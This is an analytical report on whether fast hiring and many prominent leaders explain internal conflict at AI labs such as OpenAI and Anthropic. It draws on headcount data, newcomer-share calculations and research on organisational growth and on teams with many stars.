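# Do rapid growth and many prominent leaders cause internal conflict in AI labs?

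## The question, the companies and the terms

Only a handful of companies, called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, who now runs it, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its seven co-founders, including the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, all worked at OpenAI until 2020. Google DeepMind, the AI research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its own AI division. Musk left OpenAI and in 2023 started xAI, which makes the Grok models.

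Some of these companies have hired quickly and have also split in public. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements with its leaders over how to develop and manage AI, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO* recounts. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from employees and investors. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, left in 2024, as did co-founder John Schulman and chief technology officer Mira Murati.

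One obvious explanation for conflict in AI labs, stated here in its strongest form, is that they grow quickly and have many prominent leaders. When a company doubles in size in a year, many of its employees never saw how the founders settled earlier arguments. It also has several people whose outside reputations give them influence inside the company. Each has followers and could easily join a rival or raise money for a new company, but they must share one flagship model and one pool of chips, and only one of them can be chief executive. Disagreements that a slower-growing company with fewer prominent people would settle by seniority and habit therefore end in walkouts and boardroom coups. On this view, the subject of the dispute hardly matters, because if these people had agreed about safety, they would have fallen out over something else.

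### Two claims, and two senses of "cause"

That argument makes separate claims about growth and prominent leaders, and either could be true without the other. If fast growth causes conflict, conflict should follow bursts of hiring, even in a company where nobody is well known. If the cause is too many prominent leaders, a company of fifty that hires nobody should still have conflict when several people could each reasonably expect to be in charge.

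The 2020 split at OpenAI is hard to explain by rapid growth, since it came about two years before ChatGPT appeared. It fits the claim about prominent people better, but it fits a simple disagreement about AI equally well. The events of 2023 don't show which claim is right, because by then OpenAI was growing fast and had many prominent people. The two conditions tend to occur together anyway, because famous researchers attract investors, whose money pays for hiring. Causation may also run the other way. If founders quarrel and some leave, the company may recruit well-known replacements, and an outsider who counts prominent names a year later could wrongly blame them for the conflict that led to their hiring.

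In this report, growth caused a dispute if the dispute would probably not have happened in a company that grew slowly. Growth intensified a dispute if the same people would have disagreed anyway, but less bitterly or with smaller consequences. *Status Conflict in Groups* (Bendersky and Hays, 2012) describes a case that shows the difference, taken from Bruce Kapferer's 1969 study of workers in a Zambian zinc mine. Two of the workers, Abraham and Donald, fell out over rate busting (working faster than their workmates tolerated) and a threat of witchcraft. The offences were minor, but Kapferer argues that each man's interest in his standing made the dispute intense. It was unclear who was in the right, but Abraham was more central in the group and so could call on more allies, and Donald ended up leaving.

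That is one observer's interpretation of one quarrel, but it is a good reason not to treat "merely intensified" as a minor finding. On Kapferer's account, status didn't start the argument, but Donald might well have kept his place if status hadn't been involved. Similarly, a dispute at a lab could start over safety and be decided by rivalry.

### Kinds of conflict

Internal conflict here means open disagreement within an organisation that changes who stays, who decides or what gets done. Researchers who study work groups classify it by what it is about. Task conflict is disagreement about what to do. For example, one team at a lab might want to release a nearly finished model on schedule, while another wants a further month of tests because the model behaved oddly in a long trial. Relationship conflict is personal animosity that persists whatever the subject. The heads of the two teams might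 detest each other because she thinks he is a bully and he thinks she is a fraud. Status conflict is a dispute over rank, credit or influence. The lab might hire a celebrated researcher and ask him to chair the release meeting, and the engineer who used to chair it, and who ran the last three training runs, might refuse to accept the change.

Some scholars add process conflict, which is about who does which part of the work, but here it can be counted as task conflict. The boundaries between the types are loose. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) list disputes over the distribution of resources as task conflict, which would include a fight over computing power. For a researcher whose standing depends on the size of the experiments she can run, that fight is also about status.

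Real quarrels mix the types, and Bendersky and Hays tried to measure how much. Five teams of five MBA students recorded all their meetings for a ten-week quarter and copied a researcher on their e-mails. The recordings and e-mails yielded 259 episodes of conflict. Coders could give an episode more than one label, and they found some element of status in 47%. That's a lot for people with so little at stake, but the teams had no formal hierarchy, which gave them more room to compete for status than people have in a company with managers. A status element in an argument also isn't necessarily what started it.

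It helps to separate status from the other types of conflict because status is harder to bargain over. Bendersky and Hays argue that a change in rank tends to last, that it draws in bystanders because everyone's position depends on everyone else's, and that one person can rise only if another falls. Two teams can compromise over a month of testing, for example, but not over who becomes chief scientist. In a further sample of student teams, status conflict was associated with worse group performance, and restricted information sharing accounted for part of the effect.

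However, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the same two researchers later found that a team whose members don't initially agree on their ranking can do better after a status dispute settles it. A newly merged or enlarged lab may be in that position. An absence of conflict is also not ideal. De Dreu and Weingart's pooled analysis found that task conflict went with somewhat worse team performance on average (a correlation of −0.23), but never disputing whether a model is safe to release would be a more serious problem for a lab.

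### Why a resignation proves little

Departures are poor evidence of conflict, though outsiders tend to count them because they are public and arguments mostly aren't. People also leave because they are ill or worn out, because a rival offers them a great deal of money, or because investors will back them in a company of their own. Schulman announced in August 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, and in February 2025 that he was leaving Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, the company Murati launched that month. He may have left both labs over conflicts, but it's at least as likely that the new job attracted him each time, and the dates alone don't show which.

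Company size also distorts the count of departures. If one employee in ten leaves every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a company of 375 loses about 38 people a year and a company of 4,500 loses 450, some of them well known, even if the staff get on just as well. The count also misses conflict when someone loses an argument but stays, perhaps because most of her shares haven't vested. A resignation is decent evidence of conflict when the person leaving gives a reason at the time and names a decision that went against them, and someone on the other side confirms the dispute.

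### How fast the labs have grown

Private companies don't have to publish their headcount (the number of people they employ on a given date), so any series has to combine figures from different sources. The 2023 figures come from The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. Its reporter learned Anthropic's number while preparing a chart of the company's management. The site also puts staff totals on its organisation charts, including those by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025, 2026), both titled *OpenAI*. For March 2026, Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, repeats a Financial Times figure that came from two unnamed people. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

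Anthropic's headcount for November 2024 comes from Dario Amodei, quoted by Contrary Research, an investor's research site. The most recent figure is about 5,300. The newsletter thezvi reports it from page 228 of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file before it sells shares to the American public.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
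| Start of 2023 | | 85 | The Information |
| February 2023 | 375 | | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | about 300 | The Information |
| November 2024 | | about 950 | Contrary Research |
| 26 November 2025 | more than 3,000 | | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| 22 January 2026 | about 4,000 | | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | | Tetley |
| 18 May 2026 | | about 3,000 | The Information |
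| 16 July 2026 | about 4,500 | | The Information |
| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 | thezvi, from the S-1 |
| End of 2026 (reported plan) | about 8,000 | | Tetley |

Several of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Anthropic would have had to add about 120 people a week to grow from 3,000 in mid-May to 5,300 at the end of September. More likely, the May figure was already out of date when The Information published it, or it left out some category of staff. OpenAI's jump from "more than 3,000" to 4,000 in eight weeks also looks like the result of an outdated earlier figure. Contrary Research gives Anthropic 1,097 employees for 2025 and calls that a 471% increase since 2022. That implies roughly 190 employees in 2022, but The Information reports only 85 at the start of 2023.

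The S-1 employee count deserves the most trust because a company faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue per employee over the previous twelve months at $6.6 million. Dividing the $35 billion of revenue that thezvi cites for the same period by that figure gives about 5,300 employees. Both inputs come from Anthropic, so the calculation only checks whether the filing was read correctly, not whether the count is accurate.

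OpenAI has published no equivalent. It submitted an S-1 confidentially in June 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times from December 2026, still described the listing as a possibility for 2027. The plan for 8,000 employees also looks doubtful. If the July figure is right, OpenAI had apparently added few people since March and needed 3,500 more in under six months.

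There is no public staff count of similar quality for xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division. Alphabet and Meta report staff for the whole company, so their figures don't show the size of their AI labs.

Even allowing for the errors, OpenAI grew about twelvefold between February 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic about sixtyfold between the start of 2023 and September 2026. If rapid growth causes conflict, these multiples alone would predict that Anthropic is the more divided company. But multiples tend to be larger for a company that starts small, and in absolute terms the two added comparable numbers of people, roughly 4,100 and 5,200. The pace was also uneven. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality. That is the company's own account, but the 2025 figure is consistent with a pause.

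For the claim that rapid growth causes conflict, the newcomer share, meaning the fraction of staff who joined within a stated period, matters more than the total number of staff. At least 395 of OpenAI's 770 employees in late 2023, just over half, had joined since February. But fast growth was common that year. Cohere, another developer of language models, grew from 150 people to 275, and the video company Synthesia grew from 139 to 300. The claim has to account for these companies too.

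### Four other explanations

Conflict at these companies may come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Some people think advanced AI could be catastrophic, others think the risk is manageable, and deciding whether to release a model forces them to choose between these views. This can happen without rapid hiring. If this disagreement is the main cause, people should take sides according to what they said about risk years earlier, before they had a position to defend. If growth is the cause, the sides should depend on when people joined or who hired them. If loss of status is the cause, people who have just lost rank or credit should be on the same side, whatever they think about AI.

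Another possible cause is the design of the governing board. In most companies the directors answer to the shareholders, but in 2023 OpenAI had a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent. According to Anthropic's filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the company's directors, while the seven co-founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. thezvi reads the terms as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the Trust. If board design is the cause, the quarrels should be about who has the right to decide, and they should be worst where two bodies can each claim that right. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division answer to a parent company, so the same disagreements there should end when the parent gives an order.

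The conduct of one leader is another possible cause. A chief executive who misleads colleagues or sets them against each other can split a company of any size. Allegations of dishonesty figured in Altman's dismissal, though whether they were fair is a separate question from whether they explain the split. If a leader's conduct is the cause, complaints should come from new and long-serving employees, whether prominent or not, and should stop when the leader leaves. If they come almost entirely from people who wanted the leader's job, status is the better explanation.

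Money could also cause quarrels and departures. Mint reported that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the public offering, at an assumed price of $74 a share, though all seven have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. Sums like these can keep people in a company they would otherwise leave, and they give all shareholders a reason to resist a delay that might lower the price. If money explains the departures, they should cluster after share sales and vesting dates, and people who won recent arguments should leave at about the same rate as those who lost. If it explains the quarrels, people's positions should shift with what they stand to gain.

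Any of the four could start a dispute that growth or rivalry then made worse, so dates matter. If a memo shows that two camps disagreed about a release before the hiring began, growth didn't start that argument, though it may have made it worse. It would also help to compare two labs that are alike in growth and number of prominent leaders but differ in, say, how their boards work. Nobody will find such a pair among five companies that keep hiring one another's staff. The answer therefore depends heavily on documents, and those written before a quarrel are better evidence than what either side says afterwards, whether they are a founder who left on principle or a company describing its own culture.

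## How fast hiring changes a company

Hiring can change a company's priorities even if no employee changes their mind. If the first hundred employees came to do research and the next three hundred came to sell software, the majority view shifts. People who blame growth for conflict in AI labs usually mean something like this. Newcomers outnumber the staff who share the founding purpose, and employees lose touch with most of their colleagues and then side with those who do the same job. There is fairly good evidence that fast-growing labs went through these changes, but much weaker evidence that the changes led to conflict.

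### Newcomers become the majority

Suppose a company starts a period with N employees and ends it with gN, where g is the growth factor. During the period a fraction a of the original staff leave, so (1 − a)N of them remain. Everyone else is new, which gives

newcomer share = 1 − (1 − a)/g.

The share is lowest when a is zero, because each original employee who leaves makes room for one more newcomer. By The Information's figures, Anthropic grew from 85 people to about 300 during 2023, so at least 72% of its staff at the end of the year had joined that year. For OpenAI, the formula gives just over half, the same share that the 2023 headcounts already showed. Anthropic's share has since risen. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports headcounts from the company's S-1 of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026,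 so at least 82% of its staff that September had been there for less than two years.

The best public source for a realistic value of a is SignalFire, a venture capital firm that published estimates of staff retention in May 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. Those rates describe one group of hires, and other employees may be more or less likely to leave. But an error in a has little effect on the newcomer share, because departures add only a/g to it, and that amount shrinks the faster a company grows.

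In *Reflections on OpenAI*, former employee French-Owen (2025) describes his year as an engineer at the company, where he helped build the coding agent Codex. He writes that OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees when he joined in May 2024 to more than 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30% by length of service.

| Company and period | Headcount | g | Newcomer share if nobody left | Newcomer share at SignalFire's rates |
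| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5 | 72% | 75% |
| OpenAI, February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.1 | 51% | 59% |
| OpenAI, May 2024 to May 2025 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 3.0 | 67% | 73% |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 5.6 | 82% | 85% |

If French-Owen was in the top 30% by tenure, about 70% of his colleagues had joined after him, which is close to the 73% in the table. Solving the formula for a gives roughly 0.1, so about one in ten of the people who were there when he joined had left within the year. His numbers are round, so rounding may explain the gap between 10% and SignalFire's 18%.

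So it's safe to say that most people at both labs were new at some point, and at Anthropic by a wide margin. It doesn't follow that most people had stopped caring about the founding purpose. The formula counts joining dates, and someone who joined Anthropic last month may care more about AI safety than someone who joined in 2022 for the shares. Write s for the newcomer share, p for the fraction of the old staff who share the founding purpose and q for the same fraction among newcomers. Across the company the fraction is then (1 − s)p + sq. Take s = 0.72, as at Anthropic in 2023, and suppose that p = 0.9. If half of the newcomers share the purpose, the company-wide figure drops to 61%. If 95% of them do, it rises to 94%. (Nobody has measured p or q at any lab, so these values are only for illustration.)

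In their 1991 paper *Keeping the Faith*, the organisation theorists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modelled this problem in much more detail. They simulated companies in which each employee has a score for how fully he or she shares the culture. Their inputs include how selectively the company hires, how strongly managers and colleagues influence people after they arrive, and how readily employees leave, with those who fit badly more likely to go. In the simulations, fast growth didn't always dilute the culture, and under some conditions the culture was stable even with fast growth and high turnover. One reason, shown by the formula above, is that a company that picks its recruits well gets closer to its ideal with every batch. Misfits also leave, and newcomers can learn the culture.

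This result comes from a simulated company and depends on the company hiring as carefully at high speed as at low speed. A critic of the labs would attack that assumption, because a company that has to fill hundreds of posts in a quarter will be tempted to ask only whether the candidate can do the job.

Anthropic appears to be trying to select for purpose. Fore (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was probing candidates' attitudes in what it calls culture interviews. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* says candidates are asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, a question Axios first reported. One anonymous candidate wrote on Blind, a message board for employees, that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified the post. Most candidates can guess which answer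 the interviewer wants, and they can prepare it now that newspapers have printed the question. So the interviews are decent evidence that Anthropic wants a high q, but weak evidence that it has one. The company also had more than 600 open roles around the time of the filing, and filling them all would add another 11% to its staff.

### Fewer people know one another

A company of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of people. OpenAI had 770 people in late 2023, which makes 296,065 pairs, and 4,500 in 2026, which makes about 10.1 million. The number of pairs grew 34-fold while headcount grew roughly sixfold.

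The pair count overstates the problem, because nobody needs to know everyone. An engineer who maintains the payment system can do her job for years without meeting the people who clean the training data. A better measure is the share of the company that one person knows. If each employee keeps in regular touch with 50 colleagues, a number chosen only for illustration, she knows 6.5% of the others in a company of 770 and 1.1% in a company of 4,500. When the heads of two teams in the larger company disagree, they are less likely to have worked together or to have friends in common, and each may have to guess at the other's motives. But people who have less contact also have fewer chances to come to dislike each other. Growth should therefore reduce relationship conflict in some places and make task conflict harder to settle in others, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

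Companies deal with the problem by adding managers, because a hierarchy needs very few connections. If every employee except the chief executive has one boss, a company of 4,500 has 4,499 reporting lines instead of 10.1 million pairs. If each manager has seven direct reports, four levels, counting the chief executive, are enough for 400 people, five for 2,801 and six for more than 19,000. OpenAI would therefore have needed four levels at 375 people, five at 770 and six at 4,500. Real organisation charts are less regular, but the calculation shows why companies keep choosing this solution, since a twelvefold rise in headcount required only two more levels.

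As a lab grows, people who disagree with a decision find it harder to reach whoever makes it. In a lab of 85, a tester who thinks a model isn't ready can tell the decision-maker directly, probably the same afternoon. In a lab with six levels, she tells her manager, who tells his. Each of them shortens the objection and weighs it against other business, and by the time somebody decides, her argument may be one line in a summary. She may never hear why she lost, and may conclude that nobody listened. However, formal structure can also help her. If the company's written procedure requires the testing team to approve a release, she has a power she wouldn't have had in a small company where the founder simply decided.

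The best-known theory of how growing companies run into this kind of trouble comes from *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow* (Greiner, 1972). Greiner argued that companies alternate between quiet periods of growth and upheavals, and that the solution to each upheaval causes the next. A young company runs on informal talk and long hours, under founders who care about the product and tend to look down on management. As it grows, informal talk is no longer enough to coordinate everyone, and new employees lack the founders' dedication. The overworked leaders begin to quarrel. Greiner calls this a crisis of leadership, and the usual solution is to install a strong manager who centralises decisions. That works for some years. Then lower-level employees, who know more about the product and its market than their bosses do, grow tired of having no say, and some leave. Greiner calls this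 the crisis of autonomy, and the tester in the large lab would recognise it. Later, delegation leads to a loss of control at the top, and the systems that restore control lead to red tape.

Greiner's description of the first crisis sounds a lot like an AI lab, but his theory is weak evidence. He built it on case histories and didn't count how many companies skipped a crisis or had one in the wrong order. The phases have no fixed length, so a reader can match almost any upheaval to one of them. Greiner hoped readers would find the model obvious and treated that reaction as a test of its validity, though he admitted that the reaction might owe more to hindsight than to foresight. When the article was reissued in 1998, he added that the phases overlap, that his guess about the last crisis now seemed wrong, and that he had been writing mainly about makers of industrial and consumer goods.

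The 1998 commentary also discusses consulting, law and investment firms, which Greiner and his colleagues had since studied. This part fits the labs best because these firms also depend on a few highly skilled people. Their first phase ended with the partners arguing about whether to stay together and concentrate on one partner's vision, and a later phase ended with a struggle over how much equity the original partners would share. Neither argument requires rapid hiring, and both could occur among partners in a firm of thirty.

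A more basic problem with using Greiner to blame fast growth is that his crises come from size and age. Growth in the industry shortens the time between them, but a slow-growing company would still reach them later. If he is right, fast growth made the quarrel over who should lead happen sooner but didn't cause it. It may also have made the quarrel worse by bringing on the next crisis before anyone had recovered from the last. Greiner put the typical quiet period at four to eight years, and OpenAI grew about twelvefold in less than four. He also thought easy profits could postpone a crisis. This makes the labs a poor test of his theory, because investors have given them so much money that the money alone might explain why a lab is calm.

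Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger reach a gloomier conclusion than Harrison and Carroll. In their mathematical model of company culture, a firm can start with a cooperative culture that gives it an advantage in a fast-changing industry. Cooperation then collapses quickly at a critical size, which depends on how employees learn from one another and on the limits of human cognition. The two models don't strictly contradict each other, since careful hiring could preserve a culture until the company passes the critical size. But here too the problem comes from size, so a lab that took twenty years to reach 4,500 people would also face it.

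### Groups form around jobs

The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Altman described the groups inside OpenAI as "tribes" when he wrote to staff in 2019. OpenAI was then a small research organisation, ChatGPT was about three years away, and no one yet had a reason to explain the later splits. The hiring of 2023 therefore can't have created the tribes.

The hiring could still have changed how much influence each group had. A company of 100 people might have 40 working on safety and basic research. If it hires 300 more and puts 30 of them in that group, the group grows to 70 people, but its share of the company falls from 40% to 17.5%. Managers can truthfully say that the company has invested in the group. Yet its members have much less influence than before on any decision that depends on numbers, even though nobody has been unkind to them or overruled them. This seems to me the most plausible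 way for hiring to intensify an existing disagreement.

Fast hiring may have contributed to conflict at OpenAI. Goldman wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) that hundreds of people had joined since the end of 2022, many with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees tended to come from AI research or safety. She suggested that a clash between the two groups might explain some of the company's troubles that May. Daniel Newman, an industry analyst, told her that OpenAI's culture had risen out of "super-hyper-growth" and was showing signs of stress fractures. He called himself an outsider and said some of the same problems are common in any startup growing that fast. If they are, growth doesn't explain why OpenAI in particular was publicly losing senior people.

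The departing employees didn't describe a clash with newcomers either. Leike objected to the company's priorities, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned the same month, wrote that tech companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them, and Goldman took her to mean OpenAI. If Goldman was right, management was dividing people who had similar concerns, and the cause was a leader's conduct rather than the hiring.

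The new sales and product staff may have given OpenAI's leaders more reason to ship, and so shaped the priorities that Leike objected to. But the customers would have had the same effect. ChatGPT brought OpenAI a huge number of users, and the company had to hire to serve them. Even if it had somehow served them all with 400 employees, it would still have had strong commercial reasons to release products quickly, and Leike might well have resigned anyway. Headcount and commercial success rose together at OpenAI, and most writers who blame growth don't say which of the two they mean.

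The best evidence that tenure and type of job affected people's views comes from French-Owen. He wrote that OpenAI employees had very different goals depending on their tenure and their part of the company, and that those who had been there longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good. Research, applied engineering and sales also worked to different timescales. He wrote that on the Codex launch the company measured everything in paid subscriptions, which would make little sense to someone running a two-year research project. This is one person's impression, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, and the rest of his post is full of praise for the company.

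Whether such differences divide a company into camps depends on who influences whom. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison later simulated an organisation in which every member influences every other, with the strength of that influence depending on how culturally similar the two are. If real employees behave like that, a sales team and a safety team that start far apart could influence each other less and less. But everyone in the simulation has some influence on everyone else, which tends to make them more alike. A lab with six levels of management and separate product and research divisions gives people fewer chances to be influenced by someone in another job.

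### Disorder is easier to find than conflict

Much of what insiders report about fast hiring is mere mess and falls short of internal conflict.

French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", and listed internal communication, reporting lines, shipping products, managing people and hiring. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, a colleague told him there wasn't one, though there was one by the time he left. Different teams had written perhaps half a dozen software libraries for the same purposes. The main server codebase had accumulated code that didn't belong there, and the automated tests failed more often than he expected.

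Some of this disorder may even have prevented feuds, and none of it sounds like one. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex before it decided to push for a launch, because small groups could start building without asking permission. In a more orderly company, a committee would have picked one design at the start and the other teams would have lost an argument, but at OpenAI they could all keep working for a while. The risk of conflict comes later, when the company has to choose one version to launch or when the teams need something that it can't give to all of them. French-Owen's team merged with another team at about that point. He called the merger slightly chaotic and described no bitterness. When the combined team ran short of engineers before the launch, it asked the managers of ChatGPT for help and had two more people the next day.

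He also wrote that he did not leave because of any personal drama. He had started a company before, and found it hard to be one of 3,000 employees. Growth may well have contributed to his departure without any quarrel. He attributed about 70% of the departures of OpenAI's leaders to a similar cause, since nearly all of the leaders were doing a drastically different job from the one they had held two or three years earlier. Greiner made much the same point in 1998, writing that senior managers often leave a growing company because they no longer suit its needs, not because they are bad managers.

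The 70% is a guess, however, and French-Owen was badly placed to make it. He spent a year in product engineering, far from any argument between executives over safety or control. He wrote only weeks after leaving, thanked his former colleagues by name and said he might go back. His post is good evidence about what it was like to build software at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about why a chief scientist or a chief technology officer resigned. Even if he is right, his explanation doesn't cover 30% of the departures.

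Hao reports that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether to cap hiring at 250 to 300 people, and that in some weeks 30 to 50 people joined. If those weeks were in 2023, they must have been exceptional, because OpenAI added an average of about nine people a week between February and the end of that year. But even a single week with 40 new hires at a company of 500 means that one person in thirteen has just started and needs help from colleagues who have their own work.

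The argument over the hiring cap was a real disagreement about growth among people with the power to decide. But the employees in question hadn't arrived yet, so they can't have caused it. The dispute suggests that some leaders expected fast hiring to do harm and said so in advance. That is stronger evidence than a complaint made afterwards, although a leader might also favour a cap for ordinary reasons such as cost.

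Anthropic raises a similar concern in its S-1, warning investors that rapid growth could undermine its culture. The warning alone is weak evidence of an actual problem, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose the risks it faces, and its lawyers have every reason to leave nothing out. It is one of 88 risk factors, by Mint's count, which fill 93 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* puts SpaceX's list at 38 pages and classes the loss of key staff among the mundane risks in Anthropic's. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says companies preparing to list commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate.

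A risk factor is informative when the company admits that the problem has already happened. In the first of the 88 risk factors, Anthropic states that its models have behaved in unintended ways in the past. From a warning that growth could damage the culture, investors learn only that the company's lawyers considered the possibility.

SignalFire's retention figures allow a rough test of whether growth drives people out. If growth diluted the culture and made early employees unhappy enough to leave, the effect should be strongest among people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023. The company grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 940 two years later. Yet 80% of these early employees stayed at least two years, the highest rate among the large AI companies SignalFire compared. OpenAI grew by a smaller multiple over the same period and kept 67%. Google DeepMind, a much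 older organisation, kept 78%.

The simple version of the growth explanation predicts the opposite, but the test has a weakness. Anthropic's shares were rising steeply in value, so an employee who hated what the company had become would still have had a strong financial reason to stay. Some of the 80% may have been unhappy and said nothing, or argued and lost. Anthropic's early staff may also have agreed with one another more than OpenAI's did, which would have let the company absorb many newcomers without much conflict among its leaders.

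## What studies of teams with many stars have found

The second part of the claim about AI labs, after rapid growth, is that they have too many stars, meaning people whose reputation outside the organisation gives them standing inside it. There seems to be no direct study of this in AI labs, but researchers have studied Wall Street analysts, professional athletes, executives and MBA students. Their best-known finding is that a team gets worse once it has too many stars, but the evidence for that is weaker than its fame suggests. They also found that people who are used to power have trouble agreeing with one another. This finding is less famous, but it has better evidence and is more relevant to conflict.

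### How stars could get in each other's way

Suppose a lab hires five researchers who each led a team in their last job, and assigns all five to the same model. Each expects the final say on how to train it. Until they know whose opinion will win, each has a reason to overstate her confidence in her own plan, look for allies, and withhold an awkward test result until it helps her case. This leaves them less time to work on the model, and the others make decisions without knowing the result.

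Overbeck, Correll and Park (2005) argued in *Internal Status Sorting in Groups* that a group of people who all expect high status can't remain a group of equals, because somebody has to follow and do the dull work. The group therefore sorts its members into ranks, and most of them end up lower than they expected. People with high self-esteem tend to take this badly. However, the chapter is mainly theory, and they support it partly by saying they couldn't think of a flat group of high-status people that had stayed flat. They also point out that a brilliant baseball hitter with poor social skills may have little status among his teammates. An outsider who counts the famous names at a lab could therefore overestimate how many people are competing to lead it.

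Bendersky and Hays's recordings of five MBA teams contain examples of the behaviour. One student flatly refused a teammate's request for information. In another argument, a low-ranking member wouldn't accept the group's view about when people stop building apartments. A higher-ranking member told this person to think rationally, and the person seemed to drop out of the discussion. More often, people kept interrupting each other. When an argument was purely about the assignment, the students typically took turns, agreed on an answer and moved on.

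Overall, 47% of conflicts had a status element, but the share varied widely between teams. Two of the five teams produced 94 of the 121 episodes, and 59% of their conflicts involved status, compared with 27% in the other three. All five worked under the same conditions, so those conditions evidently allow a lot of status conflict without making it inevitable. Personalities may explain the difference, or one early quarrel that the team never settled.

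Bendersky and Hays also found that the link between task conflict and performance depended on how much status conflict a group had. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether arguments over the task help. In an AI lab, an argument about whether a model is safe to release could be useful, but much less so if two people's ranks depend on the outcome.

A hypothetical example shows how rivalry could make a team worse. Suppose each star adds 10 units of output, but every pair of stars loses 3 units by competing. The first star adds 10. The second adds 7, because there is now one pair, the third adds 4 and the fourth adds 1. A fifth would form four new pairs, which would lose 12 units, so the team's output would fall by 2. If the stars worked separately, each would add the full 10.

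Researchers usually describe this pattern with the equation

performance = b1·s + b2·s²,

where s is the number of stars or their share of the team. A positive b1 and a negative b2 give an inverted U, which rises, flattens and then falls. The slope is b1 + 2·b2·s, so the peak is where that equals zero, at s = −b1/(2·b2). In the example b1 is 11.5 and b2 is −1.5. The peak is at 3.8 stars, so the best whole number is four.

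But a team of four stars has six competing pairs, while a team of two has only one. In the example, the team with the highest output also has a lot of rivalry. A study of performance can therefore miss conflict if the stars are good enough to make up for it.

### Wall Street analysts

*Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, 2011) studied analysts who forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares. Stars were the winners in Institutional Investor magazine's analyst rankings from 1996 to 2001. According to Providence Business News' *Can a company have too much talent*, the sample included more than 6,000 analysts in 246 research departments, and being picked as a star is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The researchers judged each department's performance from a survey of 3,000 clients, who rated qualities such as service and forecast accuracy.

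Departments with more stars did better up to a point and then worse, even after the researchers controlled for individual performance, department size and the firm's prestige. According to strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams*, the turning point came when stars made up 44.6% of the analysts at the most prestigious firms, such as Morgan Stanley, and 70% at less prestigious ones.

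The pattern was strongest where the stars covered only a few sectors of the economy. Groysberg and colleagues thought that analysts with similar expertise probably worked together badly. If that carries over to AI labs, five famous people who all train language models are more likely to clash than five who each work in a different area, such as chips, safety or policy.

Of the performance studies, this one is the most relevant to AI labs, because the analysts were highly paid experts and the researchers measured reputation separately from ability. But a fall in client ratings doesn't show that the analysts were in conflict. A department may gain little from a fourth expert on the same industry even if all four get along, and clients may judge a department with many well-known analysts more harshly.

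### Basketball, football and baseball

Sport has better data because it is clear which team won. *The Too-Much-Talent Effect* (Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues, 2014) predicted that adding stars would eventually harm teams in basketball and football, but not in baseball, where players depend less on one another.

"The Too-Much-Talent Effect" (2014) analysed 297 NBA team-seasons from 2002 to 2012, counting a player as top talent if he was in the best third of the league by wins added to his team. The estimated coefficients, 1.61 for the share of top talent and −1.83 for its square, put the peak in win percentage at 44% top talent. For football, the study examined national teams trying to qualify for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups. It measured talent by the number of players under contract to the world's richest clubs, and performance by FIFA ranking points. Performance again rose with talent and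 then fell. In 300 baseball team-seasons, the study found no point at which more talent made a team worse.

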